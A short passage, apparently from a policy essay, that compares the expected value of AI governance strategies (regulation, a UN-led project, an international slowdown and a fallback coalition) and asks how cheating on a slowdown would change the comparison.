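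Governments could regulate AI companies without a treaty, but competition between the companies would leave more risk. A UN-led project might produce the best future and still not be worth pursuing, because it would almost certainly never happen.

The slowdown does well despite its low chance of success because failed talks would leave the world in the same race as before. That assumption is generous. If failure usually meant that one side had secretly cheated, and this lowered the value of a failed slowdown to 0.06, the slowdown option would be worth only 0.067, less than the race.

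A government could seek a slowdown first and turn to the coalition only if the talks failed. This combination would be worth about 0.082, more than anything in the table. It would work only if the talks left enough time for the coalition and preparations for the coalition didn't convince China that the talks were a trick.
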